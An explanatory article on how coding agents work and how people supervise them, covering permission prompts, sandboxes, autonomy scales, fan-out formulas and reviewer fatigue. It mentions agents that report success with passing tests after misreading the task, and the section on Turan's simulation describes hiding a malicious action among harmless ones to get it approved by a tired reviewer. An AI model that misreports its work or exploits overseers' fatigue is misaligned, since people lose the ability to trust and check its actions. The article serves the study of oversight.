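# Autonomous Coding Agents and Human Attention

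## How coding agents take over a task

A coding agent is an AI model that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges a software task done. The user describes the task in ordinary language and can then do something else. Two of the best-known coding agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Use has spread quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the programmers' website Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents, and a smaller follow-up from April 2026 in which 59% did.

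Code completion, the older kind of AI help, works on a much smaller scale. The tool suggests the next line or few lines as the programmer types, and the programmer presses a key to accept them or keeps typing to ignore them. No suggestion enters the program without that keystroke, and the programmer is already looking at the place where it goes. An agent may open a dozen files, change several of them and run a string of commands between two messages from the person. Wu and colleagues describe how this adds to the developer's job of supervision, which now includes understanding changes across files and sessions, monitoring work that has many steps, deciding when to intervene and answering requests for approval. Because people no longer accept each line, they save time but know less about how the code was written.

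### The agent's cycle

A language model on its own can only produce text. The software around it, which engineers call a harness, supplies tools for searching and editing files, running commands and looking things up on the web. The model and the harness then work in a loop.

1. The harness gives the model the person's request, along with any standing instructions for the project and the conversation so far.
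2. The model works out what to do next. On a large job it may write a plan first.
3. The model issues a tool call, for example an instruction to run the project's tests.
4. If the permissions allow it, the harness carries out the call and returns the result, such as an error message or the contents of a file.
5. The model reads the result and either issues another call or writes a final answer and stops.

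Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a page of the product's manual, gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit the code and run the tests again. It uses each result to choose its next step and can chain dozens of actions this way.

A turn is the work an agent does between a human message and the point where the agent stops, and a session is a connected series of turns on one piece of work. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a turn ends when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more information. The model may therefore stop because it judges a task complete when it isn't.

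### A bug fix, minute by minute

In an invented example, a company sells theatre tickets online, and customers in New York who buy late in the evening get receipts with the next day's date. A developer assigns the bug to an agent. The agent runs in a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, network addresses and commands it can use. When a step would exceed those limits, the developer sees a permission prompt, a request to allow one specific action. The agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed code change that someone reviews before merging it into the project.

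| Time | Agent | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Idle | Writes the request: fix the receipt date, leave the payment code alone, show a plan first |
| 9:02 | Searches the project, reads four files, finds a function that prints dates in universal time | Answers email |
| 9:05 | Presents a plan and stops: write a test that reproduces the fault, convert times to the customer's time zone, run all tests | Reads the plan, adds refund emails to it, approves |
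| 9:07 | Writes the test and runs it; it fails, as it should | Reads a colleague's design document |
| 9:10 | Requests permission to download a time-zone library, then waits | Still reading; has not seen the prompt |
| 9:14 | Waits | Notices the prompt, reads the command, allows it once |
| 9:15 | Installs the library, edits the date function, runs the tests | Back to the document |
| 9:18 | Starts to change the monthly sales report, which uses the same function | Glances at the screen and types a correction: leave the sales report as it is |
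| 9:19 | Reverses that edit, gives receipts and refund emails their own conversion, runs the tests until they pass | Back to the document, then off to a meeting |
| 9:24 | Opens a pull request with a summary and stops | In the meeting |
| 9:50 | Idle | Reads 41 changed lines in three files |
| 9:58 | Idle | Merges the change |

The developer spent 14 of those 58 minutes on the job, eight of them after the agent had stopped. The agent worked for 15 minutes and waited another five for an answer to a prompt. (These times are made up; usage logs record how long real turns last.) The developer noticed the altered sales report at 9:18 mostly by luck. If the developer had looked ten minutes later, the alteration would have been part of the finished change, and only the review at 9:50 could have kept it out of the company's accounts.

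### Where the person can step in

At 9:00 the developer set the task and two kinds of limits. One kind is an instruction to the model, such as "Leave the payment code alone," which works only as long as it is in the text the model is working from and the model follows it. A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session reaches that limit, Claude Code compresses the conversation into a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost, and advises users to put lasting rules in a project file instead.

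A sandbox limits what an agent can do without relying on the model's memory. OpenAI (2026) describes the sandbox it uses to run Codex internally, which sets where the agent can write, whether it can reach the network and which file paths stay protected. A network policy lets the agent reach expected addresses, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Separate rules let common harmless commands through and stop or hold dangerous ones. Administrators can also impose requirements that individual users cannot override.

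At 9:05, the developer could review a short plan before any files had changed. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent explores the project and proposes a plan without editing the source files. Adding the refund emails at that point took one sentence, whereas waiting until 9:50 would have required another turn and another review.

Action approval, the user's decision on a permission prompt, covers what the agent does while producing the code. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the code for a reviewer to find. In Codex, the user can allow an action once or allow that type of action for the rest of the session. How often prompts appear depends on the settings. Claude Code's manual mode prompts the user before file edits and shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system), while another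 mode allows edits and simple file operations without a prompt but still prompts for other commands.

In Claude Code's Auto mode, a separate AI model checks most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. Anthropic has made this the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, so new users typically start in Auto mode and have to change a setting to get the approval prompts back. OpenAI's Codex has an equivalent called *Auto-review*, which sends requests to cross the sandbox boundary to a second agent but leaves the boundary itself unchanged. Neither the user nor the second agent reviews actions that the sandbox already permits, so the choice of boundary is at least as important as the choice of reviewer.

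Interrupting is the only form of control during a turn that the user has to start. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the running action, and the agent waits. A typed correction, like the one at 9:18, takes effect in the same turn, once the current tool calls finish. The harness also takes a snapshot of each file before the agent edits it, so the user can undo the edit. The snapshots cover only files, so they cannot reverse a change to a live database or undo a deployment (the release of software to the machines that customers use).

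Code review, the examination of the change before accepting it, is the only one of these points still open to a developer who was away for the whole turn. Passing tests help, but only for the cases they cover. If some of the ticket company's customers have no time zone on file, and no test includes such a customer, those customers' receipts may still show the wrong date. An error that the available checks do not reveal is called a silent defect.

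### Foreground, background and parallel runs

In a foreground run, the agent works in an open window where the person can watch, even if they mostly don't. In a background run, it works out of sight, perhaps on a remote machine, and the person gets a notification or a finished pull request. Anthropic lists the terminal, the workplace chat program Slack and automated build-and-test pipelines among the places where people can use Claude Code. The agent follows the same cycle in each, but the controls within the person's reach differ. Nobody is there to glance at the screen during a background run, and a prompt that waited four minutes for the ticket developer could wait all night, which is a strong reason to settle permissions in advance.

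A developer can also run several agents at once, each in its own session with its own working copy of the project, so that they do not overwrite one another's files. In theory, the ticket developer could have fit three more such fixes into the 44 minutes spent elsewhere, provided the prompts and finished work never arrived at the same time.

An agent can also start helpers, called subagents. Each works with a separate memory and returns a summary to the main agent when it finishes. The person has a single conversation to follow, but the main agent knows the subagents' work only from their summaries.

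### What "autonomy" means

People use "autonomy" to mean three things that can vary independently: how long an agent runs, how hard its tasks are, and how much it may decide and do before a person must act. The word is best reserved for the third, because control over the agent depends directly on it.

An agent's running time is a poor guide to its ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, the new model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulated timings, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. A long run may mean that the task is hard, the model is slow, or the agent is repeating steps without making progress.

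In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they argue that developers can choose it separately from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one can have a lot if it handles simple, well-defined jobs alone. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator, but does so all day without supervision, has high autonomy and low agency. In these terms, a sandbox mainly limits agency and a permission prompt limits autonomy, so a company can tighten one while loosening the other.

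Their scale has five levels, each named after the role left to the user. The last column applies them to the ticket company's bug.

| User's role | Division of work | What the user can do | The receipt bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and drives; the agent helps on request | Control the whole workflow | The developer finds the faulty function and asks for a corrected version |
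| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and both do tasks | Edit the plan and the agent's work directly, or take over | The developer writes the test while the agent writes the conversion |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | Comment, pause the agent, request changes | The agent asks which emails should use the customer's time zone, and revises its plan |
| 4. Approver | The agent decides and stops only at blockers, such as a missing password or an action that needs sign-off | Approve, reject, supply what is missing | The agent displays its plan for information and stops only for the download |
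| 5. Observer | The agent makes every decision | Read the logs, use an emergency off-switch | The agent finds a way to do without the download and merges the fix itself |

Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's agent Operator at level 2, where the user is a collaborator. The ticket developer's role changed during the morning. The developer was a consultant while the plan was open to comment, mostly an approver from 9:07, and a consultant again for a minute at 9:18. With Auto mode on and no plan requested, the developer would have been closer to an observer, but could still have interrupted the agent or rejected the pull request, which a strict observer cannot do.

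So the scale describes moments better than whole sessions. Pilot participants in a survey by Wu and colleagues also found its five roles hard and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. The role names are also easy to confuse with those in an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that the earlier scale uses "consultant" and "collaborator" for the AI, while Feng and colleagues use them for the user. An "AI as a consultant" responds only when a person invokes it, while a "user as a consultant" has let the AI take the lead.

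The method Feng and colleagues propose for measuring the levels also has a problem. They would run an agent on a set of tasks with no help, then add user involvement step by step until it passes some threshold. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level, and an agent that passes alone counts as level 5. But a stronger model in the same design would pass with less help, so the test partly measures capability, which the scale is meant to leave out. The test would usefully show how little user attention an agent needs, but not how much control its design leaves to the user.

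### What agents can do in December 2026

The usual yardstick for the difficulty of tasks is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set, mostly by paying experts to do them. It runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success, which falls as the human time rises. In simplified form the curve is

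p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, b is how steeply success falls off, and h is the 50% horizon: when t equals h, the agent has an even chance.

In March 2025 the best models could finish tasks that take a person around 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) is METR's newest update, published on November 20, 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information, the update found that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Growth from 50 minutes to 40 hours in 20 months matches that rate.

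A horizon of a week means that the work would take a person about a week. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using the older model GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so rerunning a failed task will often produce another failure.

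Someone who plans to look away would want better than even odds of success, and the horizon is much shorter at higher reliability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites METR's figures for public models in early 2026 as about 12 hours at 50% reliability and about an hour and a half at 80%. Across the models it lists, the 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. If the working-week horizon is a 50% figure, as METR's headline numbers usually are, and the ratio still holds, agents now succeed 80% of the time on tasks of roughly four to ten hours.

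The estimates for long tasks are also rough. Of the 31 tasks in the previous set that took eight hours or more, METR (2026) had timed people on only five and had estimated the rest. METR later marked all readings above 16 hours on that set as unreliable. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added much longer tasks, as well as more open-ended ones, where the models did worse. When asked to design new tests of AI systems, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

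METR's main tasks are cleaner than most paid work because they are self-contained, come with clear instructions and can be scored by a computer. The human times are those of a skilled newcomer to the project, and someone who already knows the code would need less. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the difference between these tasks and real work is enormous. Naam compares a projection of METR's trend for September 2026, 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, with OpenAI's data on its own internal work, and finds the projection 133 times too long, which would put the real figure at about 12 minutes. Because this compares an extrapolation with one company's research work, it does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. It is still a good reason not to apply a benchmark horizon to an ordinary workplace.

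*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports the same conclusion. The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none of the models met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's general capability index.

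## How many agents one person can supervise

In theory, the ticket developer had time for three more agents. Robotics researchers developed a general formula for this calculation in the early 2000s, when they wanted one person to direct several search-and-rescue robots. It depends only on how long a machine can work usefully unattended and how much attention it needs when someone does attend to it.

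### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

A robot left alone usually becomes less effective over time because it drifts off course, or reaches an obstacle and stops. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) defines neglect time (NT) as the time a robot takes to fall to the lowest effectiveness its designer considers acceptable. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines interaction time (IT) as the expected time a person needs to bring the robot back to peak performance. For a coding agent, neglect time is roughly the length of a turn, and interaction time includes reading what the agent did, deciding what should happen next and typing the instruction.

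One full cycle lasts NT + IT, and the person is busy for IT of it. Each agent therefore takes up a fraction IT / (NT + IT) of the person's time. Fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep usefully occupied, is the number of such fractions that fit into a whole:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose an agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention. The fan-out is 25/5, or 5. The person spends five minutes with each agent in turn, and the first agent stops just as the person finishes with the fifth.

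The early papers write this differently. Olsen and Goodrich use "interaction effort" (IE) in place of IT, because nobody can directly observe when a person is thinking about a robot. Crandall and colleagues use the "plus one" form, which counts the interactions that fit into one neglect period and then adds the original robot. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) divides activity time by interaction time, where activity time is NT plus any part of the interaction during which the robot is working. A car keeps moving while the driver steers, so all of the interaction counts and the result is the same as above. A coding agent usually stands idle while its user reads, so none of it counts, and the example gives 20/5, or 4. Both answers are right because the person has five agents in rotation, four of which are working at any moment.

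### Waiting and lost context

A fan-out of five assumes that the person turns to each agent the moment it stops. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added a term for waiting time (WT):

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A machine may wait because the person is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell count the time spent rebuilding context (remembering what this machine was doing and why) as part of IT, but counting it as part of WT would give the same result, since the formula adds the two. If waiting and rebuilding context add three minutes to each turn in the example, the fan-out falls to 20/8 + 1, or 3.5.

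In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones. Problems the operators hadn't noticed caused most of the drones' waiting time, 63% of it in the easier sessions and 72% in the busier ones. Including the waits lowered the estimate of how many drones a person could handle by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The 36% came from the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired on their own unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Operators struggled most with a version that recommended changes to the schedule. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked drones that needed attention. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

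Cummings and Mitchell say the formula gives an upper limit on how many vehicles a person can control, not an exact prediction. It also treats WT as fixed, although waits grow as a person adds agents. While one agent waits in the queue, the person is working with another, so the formula in effect counts that time twice.

The table applies both formulas to some invented turns.

| Turn length | Attention per turn | Share of the person's time per agent | Fan-out | Fan-out with 3 more minutes per turn |
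|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2 minutes | 80% | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 50% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 20% | 5 | 3.5 |
| 2 hours | 5 minutes | 4% | 25 | 16 |
| 2 hours | 30 minutes | 20% | 5 | 4.6 |

With 30-second turns, the person has 30 seconds free in every two and a half minutes. A second agent would need two minutes, and remembering what it was doing could use up the 30 seconds. Each break is too short to use for anything else. The person is in much the same situation as a driver, and Olsen and Goodrich give the car as an example of a machine with almost no neglect time.

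The last two rows show why longer turns don't automatically free the person. Olsen and Goodrich note that NT and IT are not independent. They imagine a robot that can run alone for a long time on orders written in formal logic, but the orders take so long to write that the user gains nothing. With coding agents, the extra work tends to come at the end, because a two-hour turn may produce a change that takes half an hour to read.

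### How well the formula predicts

Olsen and Wood could not measure interaction time directly, so they tested the equation for consistency. They built three kinds of simulated robot with identical controls: one stopped at the first obstacle, one bounced off obstacles, and one planned a path around them. Eight people, each with 18 robots available, raced to find targets in mazes for cash prizes. Because the controls were identical, activity time divided by fan-out should have been about the same for all three kinds. The results were 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88, while average fan-out rose from 1.46 for the robots that stopped at obstacles to 5.11 for those that planned a path.

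The researchers then shrank the display so that people had to scroll. The computed effort rose by at least 25%, as expected with a worse interface, but it was no longer equal across the types of robot. The simplest type, with a fan-out of 1.12, took noticeably more effort than the others because its users had stopped planning and were steering one robot almost continuously. So the equation is least reliable when turns are very short, and the 1.25 in the table's first row is less trustworthy than the 5 further down.

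Crandall and colleagues tried to predict how long one person with three robots would take to collect nine goals. They based the predictions on neglect and interaction times measured with 13 people, who left the robots alone for set periods while they did arithmetic or drove a second robot. Then 24 other people did the task. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes with the more basic controls, people finished much faster than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so people posted robots in different regions and ignored those with nothing nearby. Even there, the method ranked the different teams in nearly the right order.

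*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) reports the least favourable test of fan-out estimates. Twelve people ran eight-minute missions with two, four, six or eight simulated robots, and did best with between four and six. None of the four published methods for estimating fan-out consistently gave that result. Estimates from the basic equation rose almost linearly with the number of robots used in the measurement, because neglect time also changed. People with two robots often intervened before the robots reached their destinations, while people with eight left them alone until they arrived. Including waiting time in the equation made the estimates steadier, but they were too low.

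People also take on more than they can supervise. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) ran a similar mission with 16 people, and scores were again highest with four to six robots. Anyone given eight could have left two parked, but only three people did, and most of the rest sent in more robots than they could get out before time ran out.

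The closest experiment on coding agents is *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen developers from the researchers' own company had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks, once with their usual kind of tools and once with a supervision program added. The program suggested which tasks could safely run at the same time, summarized each session and showed on one screen which agents were waiting for an answer. At their busiest moment, developers had an average of 2.31 agents running without the program and 3.25 with it. They also completed 63% more tasks per minute with the program. The agents were equally good in both conditions, so the gain probably came from less waiting, less rebuilding of context and fewer clashes, though the design can't separate these. The tasks were short, and developers didn't have to review or merge code, which takes up a large part of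 interaction time in real projects.

### When an agent should ask

Every question or permission prompt adds to interaction time and may leave the agent waiting. An agent that asks less can therefore raise its user's fan-out, but it also takes more decisions that nobody has checked. A simple rule covers the trade-off for a single action. Asking pays if

p × L × d > c

where p is the chance that the user would not want the action, L is the loss if it goes ahead anyway, d is the chance that the user catches it when asked, and c is the cost of the interruption.

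Suppose an agent wants to run a command on the ticket company's customer database. In this invented example, the command has a 2% chance of being a mistake, a mistake would take 600 minutes to repair, and an interruption takes five minutes. A perfect reviewer (d = 1) saves 0.02 × 600 × 1 = 12 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. A reviewer who approves most things without reading them might catch 30% of mistakes, which saves only 3.6 minutes on average. The interruption takes longer than that, so asking loses time overall.

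That doesn't make the command safe to run. The rule only compares asking with going ahead, and with a poor reviewer both are bad options. The company would do better to change the other quantities. A backup that cuts the repair to ten minutes reduces the expected loss to 12 seconds, and a sandbox that keeps the agent away from the customer database removes the need to decide. If the loss were 6,000 minutes, even the poor reviewer would be worth asking, but a check that misses 70% of mistakes that size would still be inadequate. Poor review is the usual situation, since d was well below 1 in experiments with real developers.

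The reasoning goes back to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), which describes LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz assigned a value to each combination of what the program did and what the user wanted, and had the program choose the option with the highest expected value. This produces two thresholds for the estimated chance. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

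The rule for coding agents is a simplified form of the upper threshold. A wanted action has a value of 0 and an unwanted one has a value of −L. Asking lowers the value by c either way, and the user still misses an unwanted action with probability 1 − d, so the expected value of asking is −c − p(1 − d)L. The expected value of acting is −pL, so asking is better when p × L × d > c. Horvitz had no separate term for a user who answers carelessly, which hardly mattered for a calendar entry that the user could see and delete.

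Horvitz also let c vary from minute to minute. The cost of an unwanted interruption is higher when the user is deep in another task, and LookOut waited longer before offering help with a long message, since the user would still be reading it. With several agents, the cost also depends on the other questions in the queue. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several tasks that share one person and assigns a cost to each of four things: each period a task remains unfinished, weighted by urgency; each search the agent makes for the answer on its own; each notification; and each answer the person gives. The aim is to minimise the expected total over all the tasks. If the agent withdraws a question before the person gets to it, the question adds only the notification cost. In this model, an agent with an unimportant question may do better to keep searching than to join the queue.

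*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) takes a blunter approach and gives the agent a budget of questions. Once the budget is used up, the system refuses further optional questions and the agent carries on without an answer. The method also scores how demanding and how justified each question was, because three quick questions may demand less of a person than one that requires an hour of reading. A budget is easier to apply than the rule above, since nobody has to estimate p or L, but the agent may use it up before reaching the question it most needs to ask.

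### A reviewer who tires

All of this treats d as fixed, although the hundredth prompt of the day probably gets less attention than the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation in which d falls as prompts accumulate. The simulation involved no human reviewers, as Turan makes clear.

The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity C. After that, each further review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, until it bottoms out at 20%:

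r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of reviews so far. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th on. Turan combined this with 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and a language model that scored how risky each one was. Actions above a chosen score went to the reviewer and the rest ran automatically. Turan then varied the cut-off and counted how many dangerous actions got through, either because the software let them run or because the tired reviewer approved them.

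| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, sending the reviewer all actions was less safe than sending about two-thirds of them. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and a cautious setting that sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. With a setting that sent 26%, the attacker needed more than 100 harmless actions to raise that chance above zero.

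As Turan acknowledges, the general shape of these results follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The specific figures depend on a slope and a floor that Turan chose without fitting them to human data. The simulated reviewer never recovers, though real reviewers take breaks. It also never makes a mistake when fresh, which is too generous. The safest setting still sends most actions to the person, so the model does not support removing prompts in general. Most of the 125 actions were dangerous by Turan's labels, whereas most requests in ordinary work are presumably harmless, so the best share to send to the person could be much lower.

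The model adds to the rule that a prompt not only takes up the five minutes but also makes the reviewer worse at checking every later one. Suppose the database agent will send ten more prompts today, each with an expected loss of 12 minutes if nobody checks. If one extra review lowers the later catch rates by two percentage points, it adds an expected loss of 10 × 12 × 0.02, or 2.4 minutes, to the five-minute interruption, for a total of 7.4. A reviewer who now catches 60% of mistakes saves an expected 7.2 minutes by answering, which is more than the interruption takes but less than the total.

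### Where coding agents break the assumptions

The fan-out formula assumes independent tasks. Crandall and colleagues define robots as independent if none can do another's job and none affects another's performance. The robots in their mazes were sometimes not independent, which helped because people could ignore a badly placed robot. In programming, dependence between tasks more often hurts. Of the 16 developers in the experiment by Long and colleagues, 14 had experienced agents making overlapping or conflicting edits. A developer in their earlier interviews found that reconciling such edits took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. Separate working copies only postpone the conflict until someone merges the changes. Agents can also differ in how long they can be left alone. If one needs attention every two minutes and another takes five minutes to deal with, the first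 will sit idle while the person deals with the second, whatever the average fan-out.

It also assumes that the person knows the neglect time, at least on average. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it without users, by giving a robot a random goal and timing it until it got stuck. The results were consistently too high, because real users stepped in early when they saw trouble coming, or didn't trust the robot with a distant goal. A coding agent's turn is even harder to predict, since it may run for 40 minutes or stop after one minute to request a password. At a fan-out of five, the person in the example has no spare time, so any irregularity leaves an agent waiting. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. If each agent takes 20% of a person's time, a 70% limit allows three and a half agents, before any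 allowance for waiting.

The most doubtful assumption for coding is that errors are easy to see. Anyone watching the screen can see when a maze robot hits a wall and stops. But Olsen and Goodrich noted that even a maze robot can be getting closer to its target while driving into a dead end. A coding agent that misreads the task at minute six may keep working until minute 20 and report success, with every test passing. Its user will record a neglect time of 20 minutes, though only the first six were useful. Using six minutes instead lowers the fan-out from 5 to 2.2. Better displays of which agent is waiting don't solve this. With the supervision program, developers in Long and colleagues' study ran more agents and finished more tasks, but they did not report significantly more control over the agents or more success in redirecting them.

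Interaction time has the same problem, because it depends on how much attention the person thinks is enough. If each agent works for 20 minutes per turn, a person who spends five minutes reading each summary can keep five agents busy. If they instead check each agent's work by reading the code properly, and that takes 20 minutes, the fan-out drops to two.

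## Why attention lapses when automation usually works

People judge how much checking is enough partly by how often the agent has been right. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, examined this for decades before coding agents existed, mostly with simulated cockpits, control panels and baggage scanners.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about chemical plants and similar processes, where an automatic system handles normal running. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

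Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps. After months of only watching, the same person may overshoot and have to correct, and then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from the correction. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often. The operator also lacks a feel for the plant's current state. People who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one, but someone called to an emergency has to act before there is time for that. A failure also tends to need unusual actions, which take more skill than normal from an operator who is out of practice. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later operators would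 not have those skills.

Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making the operator log the readings doesn't help much, because people can write numbers down without taking them in. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can hardly check those decisions one by one, and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

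The paper is a five-page argument with no new experiment. It also describes the problem as mild when the process is simple and cheap to stop, because the system can shut itself down and stay off until someone works out what happened. A newer paper, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), criticizes the field for treating people's variability as a liability to control, although its usual remedies, such as training and procedures, only work because people adapt. This criticism is relevant to the experiments below, because they count what people missed and provide little evidence about the problems people in real jobs notice and fix.

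### Steady automation and competing work

Automation complacency means checking a system less because it usually works. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In its two experiments, 40 participants used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions.

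*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with 24 people. Each person used a joystick to keep a target centred and moved fuel between tanks, while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a gauge drifted out of range. The software normally corrected it. When the software failed to, the person had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

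One group had steady software, which caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block. It caught 14 of the 16 for half the group and nine for the other half. For the second group, the software alternated between catching 14 and nine. The alternating group was soon catching more than 80% of the faults the software missed. The steady group caught far fewer, and the difference grew over the sessions. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the steady group improved but still did not catch up.

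It made no significant difference whether the steady software caught 14 faults or nine, so people in this experiment relaxed because the software was predictable, largely regardless of how reliable it was. Competing work also mattered a great deal. In the 1993 paper, people whose only task was to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the software was steady.

Calling this complacency is questionable, though, because people who seldom looked at the gauges were partly following instructions. The researchers had told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, while still asking them to supervise the software. The software also failed far more often than a real cockpit system would. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that the same thing could happen at 99% reliability or above, but they didn't test this.

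### Rare targets

People may miss something they are looking directly at if it rarely appears. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images somewhat like baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The researchers thought that people who repeatedly answer "nothing there" start to end each search sooner.

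If permission prompts worked the same way, users would miss a larger share of bad requests as agents became more reliable. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and the user should refuse 10% of them. A user who misses 16% of the bad requests lets 16 through. If the agent improves so that only 1% are bad, the user misses 30% of those, which is three. The user is much safer overall but less likely to catch each dangerous request that remains. In the rule for when an agent should ask, p (the chance that an action is unwanted) and d (the chance that the user catches it) were separate quantities, but these results suggest that d falls as p falls.

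Researchers have debated the cause of this finding unusually thoroughly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people often saw the target but had already pressed the wrong key. They had 20 young adults look for tools among other objects in 1,400 images. Half of the participants could press a key to correct their previous answer.

| Images with a target | Targets missed, no correction | Targets missed, correction allowed |
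|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When people could correct their answers, rarity no longer had a statistically significant effect. But each group had only ten people, and the miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%, so the experiment doesn't show that the effect disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) later found that people still often missed some kinds of rare target even with corrections. Fleck and Mitroff also pointed to a large study in which rarity had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later work that did find the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, so the evidence from professionals is mixed but now leans towards a real effect.

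Quick answers probably explain only some misses of rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches by 60 people with targets in 10% and 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention, which could explain why slowing people down does little good. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the misses, including making people answer more slowly and adding a second searcher. The only one that worked mixed in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

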